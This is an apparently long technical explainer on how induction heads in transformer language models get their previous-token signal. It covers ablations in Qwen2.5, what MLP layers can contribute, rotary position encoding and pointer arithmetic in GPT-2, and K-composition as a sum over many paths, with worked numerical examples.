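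In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 13-4 attends one position back, and induction head 14-3 is in the next layer. When researchers set head 13-4's output to zero, head 14-3 still attended mostly to successors across 84 sequences, which suggests that head 13-4 doesn't supply the whole previous-token signal. However, head 14-3 almost completely lost its ability to pick the successors from matching blocks.

So other components must supply the immediately preceding token, while head 13-4 seems to add information from further back. A head in a later layer can do this even if it attends only one position back, because the residual stream there already contains some information about earlier tokens, which the head also copies. A chain of such heads can carry information over a long distance. The ablation doesn't show whether the loss was in the keys or the queries, since head 13-4 writes to every position and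 matching two blocks requires context on both sides.

The same study tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary sentences. One text mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and ends in "San". Head 19-3, which had adapted well in the main task, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 2-3, which had not adapted, attended to both about equally. The pattern held across 32 such texts.

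The key at "Antonio" can't have contained the extra context here, because "Antonio" comes before the first mention of the Alamo, and in a left-to-right model later text can't change the residual stream at an earlier token. The preceding token doesn't distinguish the two cities, since it is "San" for both. Either the model learned to associate San Antonio with the Alamo in training, or it retrieved the connection from the text at the final "San" and used it in the query.

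## What MLP layers can add to the signal

An MLP layer transforms each position separately, so its output at B can depend on the preceding token only after an attention head has moved information about that token to B. The MLP layer can then change this previous-token signal before an induction head computes its keys.

If attention delivers several earlier tokens mixed together, an MLP could pick out the one immediately before the current token. It could also combine those two tokens into a feature for the pair, for example when the tokenizer has split a word in two.

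### Cleaning a blurred mixture

Suppose a partial head gives 0.7 of its attention to the previous token and 0.3 to the token before that, and writes both in the same form. After X A, the residual stream contains 0.7 of "A came before" and 0.3 of "X came before". If z is the amount of one particular token in this mixture, an MLP neuron for that token can compute

2.5 · ReLU(z − 0.3)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron writes its output in a new direction, which the induction head's keys can use instead of the blurred direction.

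| Where the token occurs | z | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One back only | 0.7 | 1 |
| Two back only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1.75 |

In the A B C A example, where a full match scores 5, the blurred signal gives B a score of 3.5 and C a false match of 1.5, so B gets 84% of the attention. The cleaned signal gives B a score of 5 and C a score of 0, so B gets 98%.

The last row of the table is a problem because the score rises to 8.75 when both preceding tokens are A, so a position after A A gets about 43 times as much attention as a position after X A. With the blurred signal, the factor was only about 4.5. A second neuron can correct this by subtracting 2.5 · ReLU(z − 0.7), which is 0 when z is 0.7 and 0.75 when z is 1. Rescaling the output to a fixed length would also work.

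The threshold works only if the head divides its attention roughly the same way every time. If it gives 0.5 to each token, the neuron returns 0.5 for both, so the order is lost. Real heads vary like this, including the main previous-token head in Redwood Research's model.

GPT-2 small also has too few neurons to give each token its own, with 3,072 in each MLP layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It would have to share neurons between tokens or clean up the signal for only the most common tokens. Larger weights in the induction head may be a simpler fix. If a full match scored 10, the blurred signal would give B a score of 7 and C a score of 3, and B would again get 98% of the attention.

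### Choosing which copied tokens count

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove that training can produce a two-layer transformer in which a feed-forward (MLP) layer selects the tokens to match. In their random sequences, each token depends on the tokens at certain fixed distances before it. These distances are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities change, so the model has to learn from the sequence itself what tends to follow what. The trained model works in three steps:

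1. Each first-layer head copies the token at one distance. With three heads, every position receives the last three tokens in separate slots.
2. The feed-forward layer turns the slots into a feature that depends only on some of them.
3. The second-layer head compares this feature at the position it has to predict with the same feature at every earlier position, and copies the tokens where the two agree.

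The model predicts at an extra blank position, so the query goes through the same copying and selection as the keys. If i is the blank position, the match at an earlier position j is

s_j = Σ_S p_S · Π_(h∈S) [x_(j-h) = x_(i-h)]

Here S is a set of distances, each bracket is again 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the weights p_S add up to 1. Training moves nearly all the weight to a single set. The match is then close to 1 if every selected token agrees, and close to 0 otherwise.

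The feed-forward layer makes it possible to multiply the comparisons. D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit has no such layer and adds them, so in X A B … Y A C … X A, the partial match at C still scored 5 against B's 7. If the comparisons are multiplied and B still scores 7, C scores 0, and B's share of the attention divided between them rises from 88% to 99.9%. The disadvantage is that C also scores 0 when the earlier text contains only Y A C, so the head ignores a match on A alone that might have been useful.

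The model selects the set of tokens that gives the most information about the next token, with a penalty for sets that seldom recur. If all combinations of tokens are equally common, an extra token is included only if it multiplies the information by more than the size of the vocabulary. The model may therefore leave out a token that influences the next one. If only the previous token matters, the model selects just that token and performs ordinary induction, and the feed-forward layer filters out what the other heads copied.

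The proof's assumptions make this selection easier to learn than it would be in practice. The heads attend purely by position, there are at least as many of them as distances to cover, and each starts with a preference for its own distance. The feed-forward layer is built to compute the products. Chen and colleagues also train that layer first, then the first attention layer, then the second, although they report similar results from training everything together. The theorem doesn't show that an ordinary ReLU layer would learn the same selection.

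One of their simulations had three heads, and the next token depended only on the last two tokens. Two heads learned to attend sharply, one to each of those tokens. The third stayed close to its starting weights and had almost no effect, because the feed-forward layer did not use its output. A head can therefore copy earlier tokens without affecting the keys that the induction head uses, so its attention map can be misleading.

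### Matching longer contexts with one head per layer

*What One Cannot, Two Can* also proves that one head per layer is enough to match contexts of any fixed length, if MLPs come between the two attention layers. It uses an MLP to isolate one token from a mixture, much as in the ReLU example.

Take contexts of three tokens. The first-layer head attends to the tokens three, two and one back with weights of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, and the resulting mixture serves as the key. For a match, the query needs the same mixture moved forward by one token: 9/13 of the token two back, 3/13 of the token one back and 1/13 of the current token. A second head could compute this directly. Without one, the MLP has to derive it from the first mixture:

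1. It subtracts 4/13 from the amount of every token and applies ReLU. The two more recent tokens add up to only 4/13 even if they are the same, so just the oldest token remains.
2. It normalises the result, so that the oldest token has a strength of 1 whether or not it also occurred more recently.
3. It multiplies the original mixture by 3, subtracts 27/13 of the oldest token and adds 1/13 of the current one.

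The MLP mainly acts on the query here. The keys come directly from attention, apart from a rescaling. In ordinary induction, the mixture contains only the previous token and the query is the current token, so the MLP has nothing to isolate. The theorem shows that an MLP can isolate part of a mixture, but it gives no reason to think that an induction head's keys need an MLP for this.

The construction would also be hard to implement in a real model. It uses vectors of 6S + 3 dimensions for a vocabulary of S tokens, which is 301,545 for GPT-2's vocabulary, whereas GPT-2 small has 768. It also gives the smallest weight to the most recent token, which basic induction depends on. If no token repeats, a context that matches in its two older tokens but not in the most recent one still gets 90/91 of the full score. A full match would therefore have to score about 455 to be 5 points ahead, compared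 with 10.8 in the earlier example with 1,000 positions.

Transformers with one head per layer, trained on random sequences of two symbols, developed a first-layer pattern like this one. When the next symbol depended on the last three, attention increased from one position back to three positions back, then dropped to zero. But attention maps can't show whether the MLP isolated the oldest token. The paper's proof about training covers only one-token contexts and assumes that the MLP already works.

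### When the match needs an MLP

*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each can approximate ordinary induction without a feed-forward layer, with an error that doesn't grow with the length of the text. Matching several preceding tokens takes more heads in the first layer, but still no feed-forward layer, as long as a learned dot product can measure how similar two contexts are.

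Feed-forward layers become useful for more general kinds of similarity. Wang and colleagues write the similarity between the current context u and an earlier context v as a sum of products:

g(u, v) = Σ_k σ_k φ_k(u) ψ_k(v)

The feed-forward layer computes the functions φ_k for the query and ψ_k for the key. The attention head's dot product then multiplies each pair and sums the products, using only as many terms as the approximation needs. The error bound grows with text length and shrinks as the feed-forward layer gets wider.

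One example is matching words with opposite meanings. For single words, a learned matrix could in principle pair each word with its opposite without any MLP. An MLP can add more when the meaning depends on several tokens together, as it may in the untraced step from "last token was Aunt" to "name of an aunt or uncle" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Recognising words in GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2 has to combine neighbouring tokens anyway, because its tokenizer splits many words, such as "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for the first step of this process in the weights of GPT-2 small. They split each first-layer attention score into six terms that separate token effects from position effects.

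One term depends on how well the two tokens go together. For "iens", head 7 scores "sap" highest of all 50,257 tokens (making "sapiens") and "Al" second highest (making "Aliens"). For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's scores separate common token pairs from rare ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, head 4 scored 0.69 and head 3 scored 0.63.

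The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last five tokens, in much the same pattern throughout the text, which makes them good candidates for combining the pieces of a word. Heads 11 and 6 scored higher than heads 3 and 4 on common pairs, at 0.81 and 0.79, but head 6 spreads its attention over about 50 tokens, so its output carries less information about the word immediately before.

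An MLP neuron can then detect the pair. Let a be 1 when the first piece is present and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for the second piece. ReLU(a + b − 1) is then 1 only when both pieces are present. Kamoda and colleagues cite earlier studies that found MLP neurons responding to words or phrases made of several tokens, including "Libertarian".

A feature for "sapiens" at "iens" shows that "sap" came before. But when "sap" appears again, an induction head has to match every word that begins with "sap", whatever its second token. It could do this if the neurons for all these words also wrote a common "came after sap" signal. The neurons would then repeat information that attention had already delivered, though they might strengthen it.

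Kamoda and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from weights, and also checked average attention on ordinary text. They studied only the first attention layer and didn't remove any heads or neurons. Their results are good evidence that GPT-2 gathers the pieces of words early, but they don't show that an induction head uses the gathered information.

### Why pair features can't carry induction alone

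GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons (12 layers of 3,072), or one for every 68,500 pairs. An induction head can use only the MLP layers before it. For head 5.5, which Cao and colleagues studied, that means five layers with 15,360 neurons, or one for every 164,000 pairs.

Most of these pairs are rare, so a few thousand neurons could cover many common words and phrases. But a neuron that detects "sapiens" doesn't help on the random tokens that Olsson and colleagues use as their test, because most of the pairs in those sequences were rare or absent in the model's training data.

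The count rules out a separate neuron for every pair, but many features can share the same neurons, each using a different combination. In principle, 32 neurons that are either on or off could give every pair its own pattern, since they have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns.

However, a shared code would have to do more than tell pairs apart. It would also have to work for pairs the model had never seen, and all pairs that begin with A would need something in common that a query from A could match. The code would therefore have to represent the preceding token in a way that works across different current tokens. Such a code is the ordinary previous-token signal written in different directions, and attention still has to supply it.

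The same reasoning applies to Chen and colleagues' feed-forward layer. An exact feature covering two earlier tokens needs one coordinate per ordered pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion for GPT-2. Nearly orthogonal directions would need far fewer coordinates but would produce small false matches. They would still represent tokens that the heads had copied.

More direct evidence comes from the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues, Redwood Research, and Singh and colleagues studied, which all learned induction without any MLP layers. MLPs may make the signal sharper or more specific in larger models, but induction doesn't depend on them.

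### Looking for MLPs in trained models

The most direct test so far removes neurons from trained models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the weights to rank neurons by how strongly they connect to a model's induction heads. It then removes the top neurons and measures how much of the induction gain, the benefit the model gets from repetition, disappears. Random sets of the same size serve as a control:

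| Model | Neurons removed | Gain lost, top-ranked | Gain lost, random (average) | Gain lost, random (largest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 | 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 300 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 17.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 1,000 | 37.1% | 5.1% | 9.2% |

In GPT-2, removing the top 1,000 neurons (2.7% of the total) does far more damage than removing any of the random sets. Loss on ordinary text rises by only 0.11 nats, so the damage isn't just a general failure of the model. Removing only the top 100 has almost no effect, which suggests that the contribution is spread across many neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* concludes that neurons support induction, but that induction heads depend mostly on other heads.

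The Pythia result is weaker. Removing the top 1,000 neurons raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, roughly quadrupling perplexity, so some of the lost induction may be part of this general damage. Removing one random set of 300 neurons did over four times as much harm as removing the 300 top-ranked neurons.

Neither result shows that the neurons contribute to the keys. The ranking combines connections to the induction heads' queries, keys and values, and removing a neuron affects everything later in the model. Early MLPs also transform the current token's embedding. If an induction head uses the transformed embedding in its query, removing the neurons that produce it would weaken the match even if they carried no information about the previous token.

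Other studies of GPT-2 have looked specifically at the keys, but they searched for heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching on sentences like the one about Mary and John to find heads that affect the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John". The heads it found attend mainly to the previous token. The same method found no head with a significant effect on the queries at the second "John", which supports K-composition as the main route on this task. But a search over heads can't find a contribution that starts in an MLP. Unless the MLPs are held fixed, the effect measured for a head also includes any part of its signal that an MLP transforms on the way.

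Two other methods also lack a separate measure of what MLPs contribute. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) measured how much each earlier head's output adds to a later head's attention score on 256 sentences of this kind. A few heads made large contributions and most made small ones, but the trace covers only heads. For masked diffusion models, *Induction in Both Directions* splits the induction heads' scores into contributions from token embeddings, position embeddings and first-layer heads, but does not list MLPs separately.

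No one seems to have published an experiment that replaces MLP outputs only where induction heads compute their keys. GPT-2 would be a good model for this experiment. Cao and colleagues found that its head 4.11 writes information about a preceding name into the residual stream, and that several components involved in induction depend strongly on a feature labelled "token followed a name", which responds to this head's output. Only one MLP layer comes between head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, that layer contains between 76 and 142 of the 200 neurons most strongly connected to each induction head.

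Researchers could run the model on two texts that differ only in the token before the candidate, then replace only this MLP layer's contribution to head 5.5's key at the candidate with its value from the other text. If attention hardly changed, the signal would be reaching the key by other routes, most likely directly from earlier heads. If attention fell, the MLP would be passing on part of the signal, but it would not be an independent source. Suppose head 4.11 supplied the whole signal and the match score was 5, with 3 points coming directly from the head and 2 through the MLP. Removing the MLP's contribution would lower the score by 2, but removing the head would lower it by all 5.

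## What rotary position encoding supplies and what it cannot

An attention head has to locate the previous position before it can copy the token there. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, among others, heads do this with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. RoPE makes it easy for a head to attend one token back, but the head still has to copy the information at that position.

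### How rotation turns distance into a score

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats every pair as an arrow in a plane. Pair l has its own frequency θ_l, in radians per token, and at position i RoPE turns its arrow by iθ_l. If R_i is the matrix that does this for all pairs at once, the score is

(R_i q_i)^T (R_j k_j) = q_i^T R_i^T R_j k_j = q_i^T R_(j-i) k_j

The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it, and turning back i steps and then forward j steps is the same as turning j − i steps. The two positions therefore affect the score only through the distance between them.

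To see the shape of this score, suppose the query's arrow for pair l has angle a before the rotation and the key's has angle b. Afterwards the angles are a + iθ_l and b + jθ_l. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If A_l is the product of the lengths and φ_l is a − b, adding up the pairs gives

score(i, j) = Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

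In general, A_l and φ_l depend on the two tokens, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate, as *LLM Biases* (2026) points out. But if a head's queries are nearly the same at every position, and so are its keys, then A_l and φ_l barely change and the score depends almost entirely on distance.

The score peaks at distance 1 if φ_l = −θ_l for every pair, because every cosine then reaches its maximum at that distance. Before rotation, the key arrow in each pair is ahead of the query arrow by θ_l. The query is one position later, so RoPE turns it θ_l further than the key, and the two line up.

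### Why two frequencies are not enough

Take frequencies of 1 and 0.1, with both amplitudes equal to 1 and the phases set to peak at distance 1:

| Distance | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.1 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Distance 7 scores higher than the positions next to the peak because the faster cosine repeats about every 6.3 tokens. Distance 64 scores even higher, because by then the fast cosine has gone through ten cycles and the slow one through one, so both are almost back to their values at distance 1. Larger amplitudes would widen the gap between distances 1 and 64, but they would have to be about 350 to make it five points.

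Real models use many more frequencies. A head with 128-dimensional queries and keys has 64. In the standard version, they fall by a constant ratio from 1 to roughly 1/10,000. If all the amplitudes are 1, the scores at distances 0 and 2 are 1.9 below the peak at distance 1, and the score at distance 7 is 16.9 below it. The previous position then gets about 77% of the attention, or 96% if the amplitudes are 2.

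The fast frequencies account for most of the difference in score between neighbouring positions. One step away from the peak, a cosine with frequency 1 has lost 0.46 of its amplitude, while one with frequency 0.1 has lost 0.005. The slower frequencies lower the score at more distant positions where the fast cosines line up again.

### Positional heads in Gemma-7B

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that RoPE is unlikely to be useful mainly because it makes attention decay with distance, which was a common explanation. The decay appears when queries and keys are identical vectors, but random queries and keys have an expected score of zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes the attention score peak at that distance.

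In Google's Gemma-7B, most of the length of the query and key vectors lies in the slow frequencies. Two heads in the first layer stand out for using the fast frequencies. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token.

Barbero and colleagues measured the previous-token head's scores on a short text. Over seven tokens, the previous position scored between 13.7 and 35.3, always at least 10.6 points higher than the current position. A gap of 10.6 gives the previous token about 40,000 times as much attention as the current one.

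They also compared each score with the maximum possible for a query and key of those lengths. The previous-token scores reached only 18% to 45% of that maximum, compared with 70% to 81% in the head that attends to the current token. So the previous-token head follows the ideal construction rather loosely, and its scores vary with the words even though the distance is always 1. This variation does little harm because the previous token's score is so much higher than the others.

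A head without position encoding can't single out the previous position on its own. Barbero and colleagues prove this using a sequence with a start marker followed by the same token twice. In the first layer, both copies of the token give the same key, so they get equal attention and neither can get more than half. With RoPE, their keys rotate by different amounts, and a head can put as much attention as needed on the previous position by using larger weights. In Goodfire's model, Braun and colleagues found a query-key pair whose strength varies with distance. This pair uses the same property of RoPE.

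### Why queries and keys barely vary

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for heads that favour a fixed distance in Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each and counted a head if it gave an average of at least 0.1 of its attention to one distance. So many heads passed at distances 0, 1 and 2 that they list only three for each distance.

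A threshold of 0.1 includes heads that copy very little. In the A B C A example, where a perfect signal gives B a score of 5, a head that puts 0.1 of its attention on the previous token raises B's score by only 0.5. B then gets 35% of the induction head's attention, compared with 25% if all four positions scored the same. Many such heads could together produce a strong signal, but Cheng and colleagues identified them only by their attention and didn't test whether any induction head uses their output.

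One measure of how much queries and keys vary is the share of their total squared length that lies along a single direction. In each model, the average share for the heads studied was above 0.9 for queries, keys or both, while the average across all heads was lower. The lengths of the query and key vectors also hardly varied.

Strictly, the cosine formula requires both queries and keys to be nearly constant. If only the queries are, the amplitudes and phases can still vary with each token's key. A share of 0.9 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 18 degrees from the common direction, so "nearly constant" is a good first approximation for these heads, but they may still respond somewhat to the words.

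Neither the weight matrices nor the residual stream is close to having a single direction, so the similarity between different tokens' queries must come from how the two interact. Cheng and colleagues found that, in the first layers of Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, token embeddings lie roughly on a cone. The embeddings differ in many ways but have a similar component along a common axis, and the heads' query and key matrices read mostly that component. Qwen2.5-7B adds a constant vector to every query and key, and this vector is large enough to outweigh the differences between tokens.

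Cheng and colleagues also tested the role of the frequencies by leaving six fast, six medium and six slow ones unrotated in turn. Attention at the favoured distance fell most when the fast frequencies were left unrotated, fell slightly for the medium ones and changed least for the slow ones. This agrees with the earlier result from Gemma-7B and with the arithmetic above.

The pattern doesn't depend on familiar text. On 500 sequences of random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their average attention at the favoured distance, and many gave that distance more attention than they had on familiar text. Positional heads are therefore more likely than content-based ones to supply the signal in the standard random-token test for induction heads.

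### A proof about training

Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce such a head. In their task, a prompt lists inputs, each followed by a number, then repeats one input, and the model has to give that input's number. The number is a linear function of the input, but the function changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to find the earlier copy of the input.

The model has two attention layers with one head each. After training, the first head puts nearly all its attention on the previous position, which copies each input to the position of its number. The second head matches the final input against these copies. This is the standard induction circuit, and RoPE provides the first head's attention pattern.

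The proof depends on several simplifications:

- Every embedding contains the same fixed component, and the first head's queries and keys can read nothing else.
- Only the query matrices are trainable. The value matrices copy everything from the start.
- Training finishes the first layer before it begins the second.
- The frequencies that act on the fixed component add up to a pulse, meaning that the sum is high at the peak and almost perfectly flat everywhere else.
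- The frequencies that act on the rest of the embedding are so slow that they hardly rotate it.

The theorem can't explain why a head would learn to ignore the words, because under its first assumption the head has no access to them.

Standard RoPE frequencies can't satisfy the pulse condition exactly, because none is faster than 1 radian per token. For any such frequency, the cosine falls at least three times as far two steps from the peak as it does one step from it, whereas a pulse falls equally far at both. (The ratio for the cosine is 2(1 + cos θ), which is at least 3.08.) The theorem therefore applies to an idealised set of frequencies. Cheng and colleagues concluded that real models satisfy the condition because they plotted the sum of the most active frequencies in each of the three models and found a similar peak. That peak can't be an exact pulse, but a real head may need only a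 clear peak that larger weights can sharpen.

### The induction head needs the slow frequencies

Rotation mostly hinders the induction head itself. The head has to recognise an earlier A whether it was 10 tokens ago or 1,000, but rotation changes the match score with distance. Suppose the query and key for a match line up perfectly before rotation. In a pair of coordinates with frequency 0.1, their contribution to the score is almost fully negative at distance 31, because cos(3.1) is close to −1. In a pair with frequency 0.0001, the contribution keeps 99.5% of its strength even at distance 1,000.

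A previous-token head and the induction head that uses its output should therefore rely on opposite ends of the frequency range. This fits Barbero and colleagues' view that Gemma-7B uses the slow frequencies mainly for content. But even slow rotations add up over long distances, and Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with only one frequency can't keep attending reliably to a particular token in an arbitrarily long text.

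As a remedy, they trained versions of the smaller Gemma-2B without rotation in the slowest quarter of frequencies. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441. Removing position encoding altogether raised it to 4.859. They didn't measure induction, so the small gain may have come from something other than better induction.

One head in Gemma-7B uses both fast and slow rotary frequencies. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The fast frequencies make the head attend to an apostrophe only in the previous position. A slow frequency, which turns only about a quarter of a circle over 8,000 tokens, favours the start marker. An apostrophe just before the current token gets a raw attention score of about 7, the start marker about 2, and everything else roughly 0 or less. A head that attends from a name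 to a title could use a similar combination to favour the nearest title.

### Why rotation cannot replace copying

RoPE rotates queries and keys only after a head has computed them, and it leaves the values alone. It adds nothing to the residual stream. In the first layer, the score is therefore

x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j-i) W_K x_j

With RoPE, the first-layer attention score for position j doesn't depend on the preceding token, x_(j-1). The argument from pairs of texts, which kept the positions fixed, therefore also rules out a first-layer induction head with RoPE.

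Rotary position encoding lets a previous-token head at position j attend to j−1, but the head's OV circuit still has to copy the token at that position. If the OV matrix were zero, the induction head would receive no information about the preceding token from this head, even if its attention pattern were perfect.

A first-layer head with RoPE can look like an induction head in one case, when the test always repeats a block of the same length. If the block is 50 tokens long, the token to copy is always 49 positions back, so a head that peaks at distance 49 and copies what it finds would pass without comparing any tokens. Varying the block length would expose such a head. Cheng and colleagues found heads in Qwen2.5-7B that peak at even longer distances (804, 937 and 1,934), although these distances get only around 0.001 of the attention on average.

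### Copying a position in GPT-2

GPT-2 stores positions in the residual stream, so its induction heads can also use pointer arithmetic, the query-based mechanism that Olsson and colleagues reported.

Exercises published on the Transformer Circuits Thread work through the weights for an idealised version. Each position vector p_i consists of pairs of numbers, cos(α_l i) and sin(α_l i), so rotating every pair by its own α_l turns p_i into p_(i+1). In the text A B C A, with positions numbered from 1, the circuit works like this:

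1. An earlier head at the last A attends to tokens that match the current one. The last A also matches itself, so the head needs an extra term that lowers the score of its own position. It then attends to the first A and copies p_1 into the residual stream at position 4.
2. The induction head computes its query from this copy and rotates it forward by one, which gives p_2.
3. The key at each position j contains p_j, so the query matches the key at position 2. The induction head attends to B and copies it.

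If m is the position of the earlier match, the score for position j is

Σ_l A_l cos(α_l (j − m − 1))

Pointer arithmetic uses the same kind of cosine sum as RoPE, but its peak is one position after the match, wherever the match is. RoPE measures distance from the current token, so the peak for a previous-token head is always one position back.

If A has already occurred twice with different successors, the earlier head divides its attention between the two occurrences and copies an average of their position vectors. After the rotation, the query partly matches both successors, so the induction head can attend to both, though each gets only about half the score of a single match.

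GPT-2 learns its position vectors instead of using fixed sines and cosines, but the learned vectors lie close to a helix. A rotation plus a small shift along the helix's axis can therefore still map one position's vector approximately onto the next.

Some of GPT-2 small's heads look suited to the first step. According to *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, three first-layer heads put almost all their attention on copies of the current token. In one of them, head 0.1, attention to a copy falls exponentially with distance. But these attention patterns don't show whether the heads copy positions, or whether an induction head uses what they copy.

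Keys seem to be the main route on the sentences about Mary and John, but GPT-2 may use pointer arithmetic elsewhere. One could test this directly by replacing the copied position in an induction head's query with one five tokens later. The head's attention should also move five tokens later if it uses pointer arithmetic, but should hardly change if it relies on previous-token information in the keys.

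### Whether later layers can recover position

With RoPE, the first step of this route fails. A head can attend to the first A, but RoPE adds no position information to the head's values, so the head has no p_1 to copy. The same exercises explain this and turn to K-composition for models with rotary encoding.

Later layers are less restricted, because earlier layers can compute positional information. In a left-to-right model, a token at position i can attend to i positions. Suppose a first-layer head attends equally to all i positions, and only the start marker has a nonzero value in some direction. The head then writes a number proportional to 1/i in that direction, and a later head can copy it.

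*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) separates two ways absolute position information reaches heads in RoPE models, through the causal mask and through the residual stream. The mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so the number of scores the softmax sums grows with position. To tell the two apart, the study removes the mask, which gives every position the same number of scores. Any absolute position information that remains must come from the residual stream. The split is approximate because the models weren't retrained, and removing the mask changes everything they compute.

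Pointer arithmetic needs position information in the residual stream that is precise enough to distinguish the token after A from its neighbours. The simple 1/i code does this poorly at later positions, since its values differ by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only about a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. MLP layers could convert these values into a more convenient form, but they can't restore differences that have been lost to rounding or obscured by other signals. Barbero and colleagues have a similar reservation about an earlier proof that transformers can recover absolute position through the mask, because the proof assumes a network that can approximate any function.

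RoPE could in principle perform the final step. If the residual stream at the last A contained the distance to the earlier A, the induction head could adjust the phases of its query so that its attention peaks one token closer. But the head that finds the earlier A doesn't automatically record how far away it was, because its values don't depend on distance. Several matching heads with different ranges might provide a rough estimate. For example, a match found by a short-range head but not by a long-range one must be close by.

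Either method would probably take at least three layers: one to work out positions or distances, one to copy the relevant value to the current token, and one to attend to the successor. The textbook circuit needs only two. No one seems to have identified an induction head in a RoPE model that uses either method, so previous-token information in the keys remains the better-supported explanation for these models.

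## K-composition as a sum over many paths

The textbook formula for K-composition has one term, for a single previous-token head. In a large model, hundreds of components can contribute to an induction head's keys, and the full formula has a term for each.

Let o_c(j) be what component c adds to the residual stream at position j, where a component is an attention head or an MLP layer. The induction head's key at j is

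k_j = W_K (x_j + Σ_c o_c(j))

If r_i is the residual stream at the query's position, the score for j is

r_i^T W_QK x_j + Σ_c r_i^T W_QK o_c(j)

In Redwood Research's two-layer model, this sum has nine terms, one for the embedding and one for each first-layer head. For head 5.5 in GPT-2 small, it has 66 terms, one each for the embedding, the 60 heads in earlier layers and the five earlier MLP layers. For a head in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting from zero), it has 496. Expanding the query in the same way gives 66² = 4,356 terms for head 5.5.

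Many of these terms break down further, because an attention head copies from residual streams that are themselves sums. Elhage and colleagues call two heads in a row a "virtual attention head" when the second copies what the first has copied. Two previous-token heads in a row act like one head that looks two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back. In their two-layer model, virtual heads had little effect on predictions. But virtual heads can reach an induction head's keys only in deeper models, because they need two layers before the induction head.

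### Large terms and important terms

Softmax depends only on the differences between positions, so a large term can be irrelevant to where a head attends. Suppose the scores in A B C A come from these sources:

| Source | Score at B | Score at each other position | B's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP output that is the same everywhere | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Previous-token head | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two partial heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
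| MLP that sharpens the signal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

B's attention score leads by 5, so B gets 98% of the attention. The largest term in the score adds nothing to this lead. Removing only the previous-token head's own term cuts the lead to 2 and B's attention to 71%. If the second MLP depends on that head's output, removing the head also removes the MLP's contribution, which cuts the lead to 1 and B's attention to 48%. In that case, the head contributes 3 to the lead directly and 4 in total, so researchers have to specify which of these they are measuring.

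*Induction in Both Directions* reports such a breakdown for induction heads in six masked diffusion models. The term in which a single first-layer head supplies both the query and the key adds between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other listed term adds less than 2.4 (MLPs aren't listed separately). Several of these smaller terms could together match the single-head term at its smallest.

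### Which terms are products of weights

The appeal of the textbook formula is that it can be read from the weights, without running the model. This works for only some of the terms:

| Path into the key | Term in the score |
| --- | --- |
| Token embedding | r_i^T W_QK x_j |
| Attention head | Σ_k a_jk r_i^T W_QK W_OV r_k |
| MLP layer | r_i^T W_QK W_out g(W_in r_j) |

Here a_jk is the earlier head's attention from j to k, W_in and W_out are the MLP's input and output matrices, and g is its activation function.

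Once a head's attention weights are fixed, its term is a product of weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore record the attention weights on a text and treat them as constants. The product W_QK W_OV describes what the later head can read from the earlier one on any text, but the attention weights apply only to the text they were recorded on.

This calculation doesn't extend through MLPs, because their activation functions are nonlinear. Matrix products describe how a head affects a neuron's input and how the neuron's output affects the key, but not the step between. For example, the "sapiens" neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1). Removing either piece of the word lowers its output from 1 to 0, so if we measure each piece's contribution by removing it, the contributions add up to 2, twice the actual output. There is no unique way to decide how much of the neuron's output is previous-token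 information.

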